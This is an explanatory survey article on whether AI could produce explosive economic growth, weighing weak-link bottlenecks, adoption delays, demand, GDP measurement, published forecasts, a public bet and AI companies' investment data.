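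The evidence for an elasticity of one half is indirect. An earlier study that Jones coauthored estimated about that value for the typical field, but it was based on differences among researchers, not machines. Jones also notes that a computer takes about a minute to invert the matrix for one large statistical analysis, which would take a lifetime by hand. Economists' learning about the economy has not sped up by nearly as much.

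In the model, AI speeds up pure mathematics and software enormously, but has a much smaller effect on drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. Jones adds in the review that an AI needing a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for people to build one. Weak links in the wider economy would then limit the benefits of faster progress in some fields, since cheaper software is worth little to someone waiting for a hip operation.

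### Replies to the objection

Davidson's main reply to Benjamin Jones is that AI can switch to whatever is still scarce. Once AI had made legal and medical advice cheap, the same systems could design construction robots or look for ways to extend life. Output might grow severalfold before the bottlenecks became severe, because expert thinking is scarce today. Jones remained skeptical of sustained growth of 30% a year, but accepted that a limited period of it, such as a decade, was more plausible.

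In Jones and Tonetti's model, research improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that, in practice, companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. If electricians earned a million dollars a year, a robot electrician would be worth a fortune to its inventor. However, expensive labor has always given companies this incentive, and machines still took over less than 2% of the remaining tasks each year. Better-aimed research therefore strengthens the case for an explosion only if AI makes that research more successful than it used to be.

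Coey also argues that the model contains little specific to AI. It has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers that companies could add by spending more. AI might also change how productive research is, so values estimated from the past forty years or more may not hold.

The elasticity is open to a similar objection. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those studies measure responses to ordinary price changes, and nobody has observed an economy in which half of all tasks became free. The history of computers is the closest test, and it provides mixed evidence. Computers' share of income has fallen since 2000, which suggests a low elasticity. But that share was close to zero in 1950 and rose for decades while computing became vastly cheaper, because people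 kept finding new uses for it.

Firms can also reorganize production to need less of a scarce task. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building among the jobs that people may keep for decades. If electricians became scarce enough, builders could put up new buildings from factory-made walls with the wiring already inside. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for better ways of doing a task but assumes that the task is always necessary. This assumption probably leads the model to overstate bottlenecks in construction and manufacturing. It is less of a problem for another job on their list, looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night.

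The simplest reply, from Bayesian Investor, is that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. The blog post predicts that AI and robots will outperform people at all the tasks growth requires by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Energy and other physical inputs would then be the bottlenecks. As evidence, the post cites AI's current ability to learn skills that carry over between tasks and the rapid increase in the length of tasks AI can complete. Most of that evidence comes from work on computers. The post extends it to physical work and argues that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint on robots.

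### How fast the last tasks would go

The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth if machines eventually do everything, and Bayesian Investor traces nearly all of the disagreement over growth to when robots will be able to do general work as well as people. The dispute is therefore over whether AI will take over the remaining essential tasks within years or generations.

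Growth depends heavily on how quickly AI improves. Suppose the share of today's costs that AI has made free rises from 50% to 90%, with an elasticity of one half. Output then increases fivefold if other inputs stay where they are, and 25-fold if freed inputs move to the remaining tasks. If this takes 50 years, output grows by between 3% and 7% a year. If it takes ten years, output grows by between 17% and 38% a year. The upper end of that range counts as explosive growth, even though people still do a tenth of today's work.

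Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of the tasks in American business in 2023. At the historical rate of automation, that share would take about 135 years to fall to 2%. For it to fall that far in ten years, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks each year, roughly 12 times the historical rate and five times the rate in the computer industry.

Some digital work, such as the AI research at Anthropic described earlier, is already changing that fast. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 or before and don't capture this change, so the historical rate is a poor forecast for such work. There is no comparable record for robots in hospitals, kindergartens or old buildings. Weak links are therefore a strong reason to expect growth well short of an explosion if AI can do only research, or only work on a computer. If AI can also do physical work cheaply,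 they are mainly a reason to expect a delay, which could be short if robots improve as quickly as AI has at research.

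## Adoption, demand and measurement

Tasks that AI can't do are weak links that hold back growth. But even when AI can do a task, it adds nothing to output until someone uses it. AI accountants will make a country richer only once the law lets clients rely on them, firms reorganize around them, and the people they replace produce something else that others want to buy. Statisticians then have to record the gain for it to appear in productivity figures.

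### Two checklists

Two reviews of the obstacles reach very different verdicts. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked whether AI that can replace workers would cause growth of 30% a year or more this century. They describe three ways it could:

- AI workers produce ideas as well as goods. Growth then accelerates if a 1% increase in machines and AI workers raises output by more than 0.68%, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.
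- AI workers could multiply quickly even without new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, output in their model grows by 30% a year if people invest a fifth of it. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing power, people would have to invest everything.
- Rapid automation could cause a one-time burst. If AI made 90% of tasks almost free and the elasticity between tasks were one half, output would rise a hundredfold. That is explosive growth if it takes less than about 17 years.

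They then judge nine objections:

| Objection | Would it block explosive growth? |
|---|---|
| Regulation slows the development or use of AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | Unlikely |
| People can't get AI to do reliably what they intend | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| The gains don't show up in the statistics | Unlikely |
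| People prefer goods and services from other people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't make growth accelerate | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics limit growth | Very unlikely |

Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is about as likely as not if such AI arrives, and they call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. Nine weak objections can still justify substantial doubt when combined. If each "unlikely" objection had a 15% chance of blocking an explosion, each "very unlikely" one had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none blocked it would be about 36%. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections are related, which makes the true chance higher than this kind of calculation implies. AI that is good at getting around one bottleneck is probably good at getting around others. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review,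 identifies regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of controlling AI as the strongest objections.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas approach the problem from the other side in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They list five assumptions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, instead of shifting to messy jobs, human service or scarce physical goods.
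3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-enabled cyberattacks don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and have bet money on a related claim. They suggest 4 to 5% a year as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies.

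Almost any outcome looks improbable if it depends on a list of assumptions that must all hold. If each of the five had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%. But some of them may not be necessary. In Binder's calculations, automated factories could double in number every year or two without any new technology, so the fifth assumption matters mainly if AI can't do the work of production. The fourth could fail slightly without much effect on growth.

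The two verdicts also cover different periods. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the whole century, while Moll and Imas explicitly make no claim about 2080 or 2100. An economy that grew by 4.5% a year until 2041 and by 30% a year in the 2060s would be consistent with both verdicts. The disagreement is about how long the obstacles would last.

### Law, licensing and a deliberate slowdown

Governments could limit large training runs, ban unsupervised AI from courtrooms and hospitals, or use intellectual property law to keep data from developers. Limits on training runs weaken over time because better algorithms need less computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from computer vision that the computing power needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, it would fall by a factor of 180 to 10,000 over ten years, so a government would have to monitor more and more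 people to enforce the same limit.

They also cite England, which banned the export of some industrial machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers got both out anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals. It is weaker evidence that a country can't restrict AI in its own hospitals, because inspectors there know whom to watch.

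Licensing leaves some tasks to people, and so do distrust of AI and a preference for human service. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output could rise if everything else became almost free and people moved to the tasks that remained:

| Share of today's tasks left to people | Output with an elasticity of one third | Output with an elasticity of about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 times | 36,000 times |
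| 10% | 32 times | 3,200 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 128 times |

Even the smallest of these gains would transform an economy, but it would count as explosive growth only if it happened within about eight years. Spread over 15 years, it would amount to growth of 15% a year. Licensing would therefore make an explosion smaller, and could prevent one if it covered many tasks that are hard to replace. But a country that let AI treat patients and approve buildings would grow faster than its neighbors, which would then have a strong reason to relax their own licensing rules.

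A deliberate slowdown could go further. Even without a treaty, companies might hold back AI they could not trust, out of self-interest. The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reports that some leaders of AI companies have called for a more measured pace of development, and that a brokerage warned this would delay the returns on AI investment. To prevent an explosion altogether, a slowdown would have to last for decades and include every country with enough chips.

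Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to nuclear weapons, which states want for military advantage and which have spread despite arms control. The comparison also supports the opposite view, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons some eighty years after the first test. But a single large country that refused to slow down could be enough to start a productivity explosion. A slowdown is still the obstacle most capable of preventing one, because its supporters could keep renewing it as long as they thought the danger lasted.

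### The time firms take to reorganize

New technology raises productivity only after firms change how they work. Georgieva (2026), who heads the International Monetary Fund, suggests in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. She expects the gains to take time because firms must redesign their products and workflows. The internet's largest benefits, for example, came from new business models, not from putting up home pages. Mukherjee, in *The AI productivity boom has begun*, similarly notes that the gains from computers came in waves long after the first investments.

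Economists call one version of this pattern the productivity J-curve. Reorganization and training raise costs at first, and the benefits come later. *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, explains that a slow start therefore doesn't prove that a technology has failed. A slow start also doesn't prove that a boom is coming.

Slow adoption spreads the gain over more years, just as slow automation does. If AI eventually multiplied output by ten, growth would average about 29% a year over nine years but just under 5% a year over 50. The slower rate is close to Moll and Imas's baseline.

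This arithmetic applies to one-time gains. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. General-purpose technologies have a longer effect because they lead to many further inventions. If AI also lets an economy keep adding workers, slow adoption would delay an explosion without removing its cause.

Growth could also come late even if adoption were steady. Suppose AI takes over 1% of today's tasks each year and does them almost for free, with an elasticity of one half. Output then grows by an average of 2.8% a year over the first 50 years, but by 32% a year in the five years when humans' share of tasks falls from 10% to 5%. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that if full automation is possible at all, even a slow route to it probably ends in explosive growth. They admit that the calculation assumes an almost unlimited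 supply of AI. If AI could supply only ten times today's input to each task, output could never rise more than tenfold.

AI might shorten the delay in adoption. If it can do any office job, it can also plan a reorganization, rewrite the old software and train the staff. New firms could build their operations around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that were slow to change. Explosive growth may not require full adoption. A simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reaches growth of more than 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and more than 30% a year at 50 to 70%. But the simulation uses an elasticity of about 0.6, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

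The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to spread in a series of S-curves, each of which raises growth for a while and then levels off. It doubts that adding workers, human or artificial, is enough to make a country much richer. It argues that countries are rich mainly because of their technology and institutions, since migrants from poor countries to the United States immediately close more than 40% of the wage gap with Americans. But this evidence also supports the opposite view, because it shows that workers become much more productive as soon as they enter a well-organized economy, and AI workers in the United States would already be in one. Moll and Imas reply that adding AI is different from adding a million workers, because AI can do only some of what a worker does.

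The evidence on adoption is a strong reason to expect a delay. It supports Moll and Imas's forecast for the next 10 to 15 years better than it supports any claim about the rest of the century.

### Will people want what AI makes?

Most economic studies of AI examine how much more an economy could produce. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) objects that few address what the extra output would be for. People may not want much more of what AI makes, or may lack the money to buy it.

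In Patel's podcast interview *What remains scarce after AGI?*, Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. Computers play better chess than any person, but people still pay to watch human champions. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of baristas in Washington, who earned about $17 an hour in 2023. Machines can already pour coffee, but the baristas' customers are rich enough to pay for a person.

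Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10% of today's tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, which they consider realistic, output could still rise thousands of times over. Nobody has measured either number for an economy with capable robots. As people got richer, they would also spend more of their income on human service, which would slow measured growth through the cost disease described earlier. The preference for humans would therefore make an explosion in GDP smaller and shorter, but it would do little to limit explosive growth in energy use, chip production or military power.

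The other possibility is that people want the output but can't pay for it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work, and the workers lose their wages. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

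Imas turns this into a simple model in which firms produce only what people will buy:

$$Y = \frac{\kappa_0}{1-m}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the spending that doesn't depend on income, and $m$ is the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. If workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar, owners spend 20 cents, and wages are 60% of income, then $m$ is 0.62. With $\kappa_0$ at 38, output is 100. If AI then cuts wages to 5% of income, $m$ falls to 0.235. Lower prices raise $\kappa_0$ to 40, but output still drops to about 52.

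With $\kappa_0$ at 40, output would fall even if wages' share of income only dropped from 60% to just under 57%. This suggests that the model omits an important factor, investment. In a second version, owners can invest what they don't spend. To keep output at 100, firms would have to invest more than half of it, compared with 15% before. Imas thinks this is unrealistic unless profitable investments become much more common. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37.

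But full automation would create such investments, as Binder's estimates for self-copying factories suggest. Demand would therefore collapse only if AI destroyed wages without making new factories worth building, which is possible but only in a narrow case. Imas also considers a collapse unlikely, because wages would fall gradually, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably step in. A public fund that owned shares and paid everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does, would give people money to spend without discouraging investment.

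Imas also discusses a slower danger, modeled in *Robots Are Us* by Seth Benzell and colleagues. In the model, lower wages reduce savings, so the stock of capital gradually shrinks and later generations end up poorer. Both models give more reason to expect disappointing growth for a time than to rule out an explosion, especially since governments can raise demand when it falls short.

### Risky investment and AI-enabled attacks

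AI companies have to pay for data centers before they know what customers will pay for AI. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a study of this spending by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter. Companies' current plans imply a 170% rise in AI-sector productivity, assuming they build data centers until another one would earn no profit. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) puts the spending at $1 trillion and warns that without such a rise it could become the largest misallocation of capital in history.

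The calculation is evidence only of what companies in one sector expect. If they are wrong, the damage could spread beyond them. Georgieva reports that the largest data center companies' share of new investment-grade bonds has risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years. These companies also invest in AI laboratories that then buy computing power from them, so one company's losses could quickly become another's.

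A crash would probably delay an explosion by making money scarce for several years. What researchers had learned would remain, and investors would return once AI was clearly profitable. Competition can also make companies invest sooner despite uncertainty, because one that waits may lose its market to a rival. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly.

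AI-enabled cyberattacks could do more sudden damage. Georgieva warns that a major attack on payments, trading or bank deposits could cause immediate losses and undermine confidence far beyond the original target. A single attack would lower output temporarily, but attacks would have to destroy about 23% of output every year to cancel out growth of 30%. They could have a larger effect by slowing adoption, because banks and power companies might refuse to connect AI to their systems after a serious attack. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, so the effect on growth depends on which side gains more. Unless an attack causes a lasting catastrophe, it is more likely to delay a productivity explosion than to prevent one.

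### What GDP misses and what it overstates

GDP values things at the price buyers pay, so it leaves out most of the benefit of free goods. Erdil and Besiroglu think this omission is small. They cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Other studies found larger effects, of a few tenths of a point. Statistical agencies can also take years to include new products, as they did with electric cars.

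Erdil and Besiroglu expect statistical agencies to keep up with an explosion, partly because early GDP estimates in rich countries don't differ systematically from later ones. This is weak support, since both estimates may leave out the same things.

The blog post *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* argues that real GDP mostly reflects the goods that technology has changed least, because goods that become very cheap get little weight. Suppose people spend half their money on computing and half on haircuts. The amount of computing then rises a hundredfold, its price falls to a hundredth, and nothing else changes. Output has risen about 50-fold at the old prices, but has only doubled at the new ones. A commenter points out that US statisticians now use chain-weighting, which updates the prices every year. That method gives a tenfold increase in this example, so GDP would record much more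 of an AI boom than the post suggests.

Health is harder to measure. Suppose a country spends $200 billion a year on treating cancer, and AI helps to discover pills that cure most cases for a total of $10 billion. Measured health spending could fall by up to $190 billion. Real health output would also fall if statisticians count operations and courses of chemotherapy, but it would rise if they count cured patients. Total GDP would recover as people spent the savings on other things and hospital staff found new work, but it would not directly include the value of the extra years of life.

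Those extra years of life could even reduce growth. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that AI will extend lives before it can treat dementia, so more workers and public money will go to care for the elderly. If most of the people living longer were retired, GDP per person would fall, even though few people would consider their longer lives a loss.

Trammell argues that statisticians could in principle add free goods and health to GDP. Even then, GDP would measure prosperity well only under special conditions, such as everyone having the same tastes and dividing their spending in the same way at every income. An explosion would make people so much richer that they would almost certainly divide their spending differently.

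GDP can also overstate the gain. It counts data centers before they prove useful. If families paid for robots to look after relatives they now care for themselves, GDP would rise by the full fee, though the relatives might be no better off. GDP also includes government spending on defense against AI-enabled attacks, although this may only restore the safety people had before.

Adjusting for quality can err in the same direction. The newsletter Import AI describes a 2026 paper that estimates that the US "AI economy" is growing by 2,000% a year, far faster than spending on AI. The estimate depends on how much more a better model is worth, and a model that performs twice as well on a test may not be twice as useful to a customer.

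Physical measures avoid some of these problems. A sharp rise in energy use or chip production would reveal an industrial explosion even if GDP did not reflect it. A cure for cancer would show up in death rates instead.

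## Forecasts, bets and economic data

Published estimates of what AI will add to yearly economic growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point to more than 20 points. Much of that range comes from differences in what forecasters assumed AI could do and how many years they looked ahead. Market prices and official statistics offer limited evidence about which estimates are right.

### The low estimates of 2024

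In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 6.8% in the same year, ten times as much, from the same formula:

$$\text{TFP gain} = e \times p \times c \times s$$

Here $e$ is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, $p$ is the share of those tasks that firms would find profitable to automate, $c$ is the average cost saving, and $s$ is labor's share of the value of those tasks. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs:

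| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that is profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The results differ because Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for each of the four inputs, and the differences compound when the inputs are multiplied. Both results rest on estimates of what GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could do, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

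The formula cannot produce an explosion. Even if AI did every task for free, making the first three inputs 100%, productivity would rise by only 57% with Aghion and Bunel's labor share, or about 4.6% a year over ten years. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out the main reasons to expect an explosion, which are machines that build more machines and AI that does research. Its low results are evidence about the first years of adoption but have little bearing on what full automation would do.

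Later estimates with similar methods are also modest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year over a decade. It also cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection of a one-time gain spread over fifty years, with AI making GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

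### Epoch AI's high estimate

Epoch AI built its GATE model in 2025 to give economists and AI researchers a shared framework. The model produced the simulation described earlier, in which growth passes 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. With its standard settings, growth reaches 23% a year in 2027, an outcome Epoch AI calls extremely unlikely.

Investment drives the result. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that sum. Investors in the model know this, so they put $25 trillion into AI in 2025 alone, about a quarter of world output. The money buys chips that do more work, and the extra output pays for more chips. Real investors were far more cautious. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) count $381 billion of capital spending that year by the five companies that build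 most AI infrastructure.

Epoch AI tried to make the model's results less extreme by adding three obstacles. AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who lose their tasks can't move to others. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation. The first two obstacles reduce investment in the first year from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still many times the real figure. The model also leaves out slow adoption and the need for robots to do manual work, which would lower growth, and any growth in total factor productivity, which would raise it.

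The model's timing is therefore wrong, and its authors say they don't know why real investment is so much lower. The mechanism could still work later, if investors become convinced that AI can do most jobs. Epoch AI concludes that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth will happen, or that it won't.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026) covers only the United States up to 2030. Korinek and colleagues wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic, the AI company that published it, benefits when customers and investors expect AI to be important. But the paper gives all its assumptions, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers replace them with their own. Charles Jones, whose work on weak links appeared earlier, is a coauthor, and the model has strong bottlenecks, with an elasticity of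 0.5 between tasks.

The calculation starts with the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, which the paper puts at 14% in mid-2026. This is multiplied by how often people use AI for those tasks, about 10% of the time, so AI was involved in roughly 1.4% of all work. The scenarios differ in how far both numbers rise by January 2030, how much more productive AI makes the work, and how often AI replaces the worker instead of helping.

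| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
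| Labor share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The share of work done with AI would have to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario, or threefold to reach the modest one.

Cognitive workers here are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of American workers. In the model, AI affects only their tasks, so those it displaces mostly have to look for other kinds of work, such as jobs as electricians or nursing aides. Data from normal times imply that searching outside one's own group of occupations is about 17% as effective as searching within it. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4%, because so many people would be looking at once for jobs that employers had not yet created. Unemployment also depends on how quickly pay adjusts.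 If wages in cognitive jobs could fall immediately, almost nobody would be out of work for long, but workers would earn less.

The GDP result depends heavily on how fast companies can add machines. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21% above the path without AI if capital is hard to expand and 43% above if it is easy. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which would raise these figures, as well as financial crises and shortages of demand, which would lower them. It also lacks the feedback from research to automation that causes explosions in other models, so it can't be used to rule out an explosion.

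Press accounts have made the extreme scenario sound more like a prediction. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials in Bangkok that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes this as a forecast by one of the company's internal models, under certain conditions. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) calls it a rise of nearly 50% in four years. The paper does not assign a probability to the scenario. In the scenario, GDP in January 2030 is 49% higher than in 2024 but 40% higher than in mid-2026, and part of that increase would have happened without AI.

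### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Participants predicted American economic growth, first overall and then assuming each of three levels of AI progress by 2030.

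In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

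The table shows median forecasts of average yearly GDP growth. The last column gives the typical participant's range, with a 10% chance that growth would be below the range and a 10% chance that it would be above it.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress | Range for 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
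| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The forecasts for rapid progress are the most surprising. The median economist expects growth of only 3.5%, even though AI in that scenario comes close to what the growth models need for an explosion and firms would have had 15 years to adopt it by 2045. Participants cited slow adoption, aging populations, infrastructure bottlenecks and the record of earlier technologies. Those are good reasons to expect a delay, but it is hard to see how they could hold growth near 3.5% for so long if machines could do most work as cheaply as people. Either these economists believe weak links would limit growth severely, or they gave more weight to past growth rates than to the scenario they were asked to consider.

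Karger and colleagues also found that long-run forecasts differ more because people disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy than because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Faster progress in AI would therefore not by itself bring their forecasts together.

The survey is poorly suited to detecting an explosion. Medians hide any minority who expect one. When Karger and colleagues pooled the answers, they treated every forecast above 10% as 10%, although some experts predicted far more. About 2.5% of the invited experts made up the final sample, and people with unusual views may have been more or less willing to spend eight hours on the survey. It is also becoming outdated, because today's AI systems already seem to have reached the software part of the slow scenario, four years early.

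The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run this survey, published further results in October 2026. In every group, roughly four in five people thought the world would change little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The question was not about GDP, so someone who expected growth of 5% could reasonably have given the same answer.

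Growth forecasts may depend a great deal on how the question is phrased. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, but instead of asking about growth, they asked what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. From these answers, their model gives median growth of 5.3% in the year to January 2030, and about 3.6% a year on average from 2025 to 2029. The public in Karger and colleagues' survey predicted 2.4% for the same five years. The two surveys are half a year apart, and the model may overestimate the growth implied by people's beliefs about AI. But many people may also not have connected what they expect of AI with what they expect of the economy.

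Professional forecasters see no acceleration in the next few years. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel of 32 predicted growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year from 2026 to 2029. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) reports that in December, Wall Street firms forecast growth of 1.9% to 2.5% for 2027, partly because they expected AI investment to rise more slowly than in 2026. Gad Levanon, a labor economist, is more optimistic. He forecasts 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

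### Predictions from AI leaders, and a bet

People who run AI companies predict much faster growth. Dario Amodei predicts 10 to 15% a year, and Wachter and Wachter quote a May 2026 prediction by Elon Musk that the economy will double in five or perhaps six years, which means 12 to 15% a year. Wachter and Wachter also calculate that if Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" meant 300 million extra workers, each producing as much as today's average cognitive worker, it would add $52 trillion a year to output, more than the whole American economy now produces. These executives see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also need investors to believe them, and they lose little if they are wrong about GDP.

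Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* gives the terms of an August 2026 bet between two groups on whether American GDP per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Ben Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The rules measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count.

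The stakes are $60,000 against $240,000, which would be a fair bet if the chance of fast growth were 20%. Presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. MacAskill's side may even think it is much higher, because it wins only if everyone is suddenly richer, when the winnings would matter less.

The condition is also weaker than explosive growth. It requires 15% growth, half of Davidson's 30%, and a one-time jump would be enough. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would just about satisfy it in 2029.

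### What AI companies' spending implies

The companies building data centers have bet far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital investments in 2022 and are forecast to spend about $755 billion in 2026. That equals 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Bloomberg's analysts expected total AI capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter* (2026).

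Wachter and Wachter work backward from this spending to the productivity gain that would justify it. Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year, and AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year. If that spending only replaced what wore out, the companies owned $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2.45 trillion, enough to replace worn-out equipment and multiply their capital by 2.7. In the model, companies want 2.7 times as much capital only if it has become 2.7 times as productive, which is the 170% rise mentioned earlier.

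A gain of that size in one small sector would add about five percentage points to GDP by 2030. The paper's upper figure, 58 points, requires two more booms of the same size, in 2029 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter give each boom a 50% chance because that expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, not because of evidence in the spending data. The data support only the five-point gain, which is about midway between Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios, and only if the companies are right.

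Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 spending themselves, since no company had published a plan for that year. They accept that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which each company builds for a market that only a few of them can win. Investment data can show what a handful of executives believe. Investment would probably rise well before a productivity explosion, but it also rose before the telecommunications crash.

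### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Period | Method and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years from 2024 | Task formula, low inputs | 0.07 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | Ten years from 2024 | Same formula, higher inputs | 0.68 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Philadelphia Fed | 2026–29 | Survey of professional forecasters | Growth of 2.1–2.4% a year |
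| Karger and colleagues, economists | 2045–49 | Survey, all things considered | Growth of 2.5% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | 2045–49 | Survey, if AI progress is rapid by 2030 | Growth of 3.5% a year |
| Moll and Imas | Next 10–15 years | Judgment about advanced economies | Growth of 4–5% a year |
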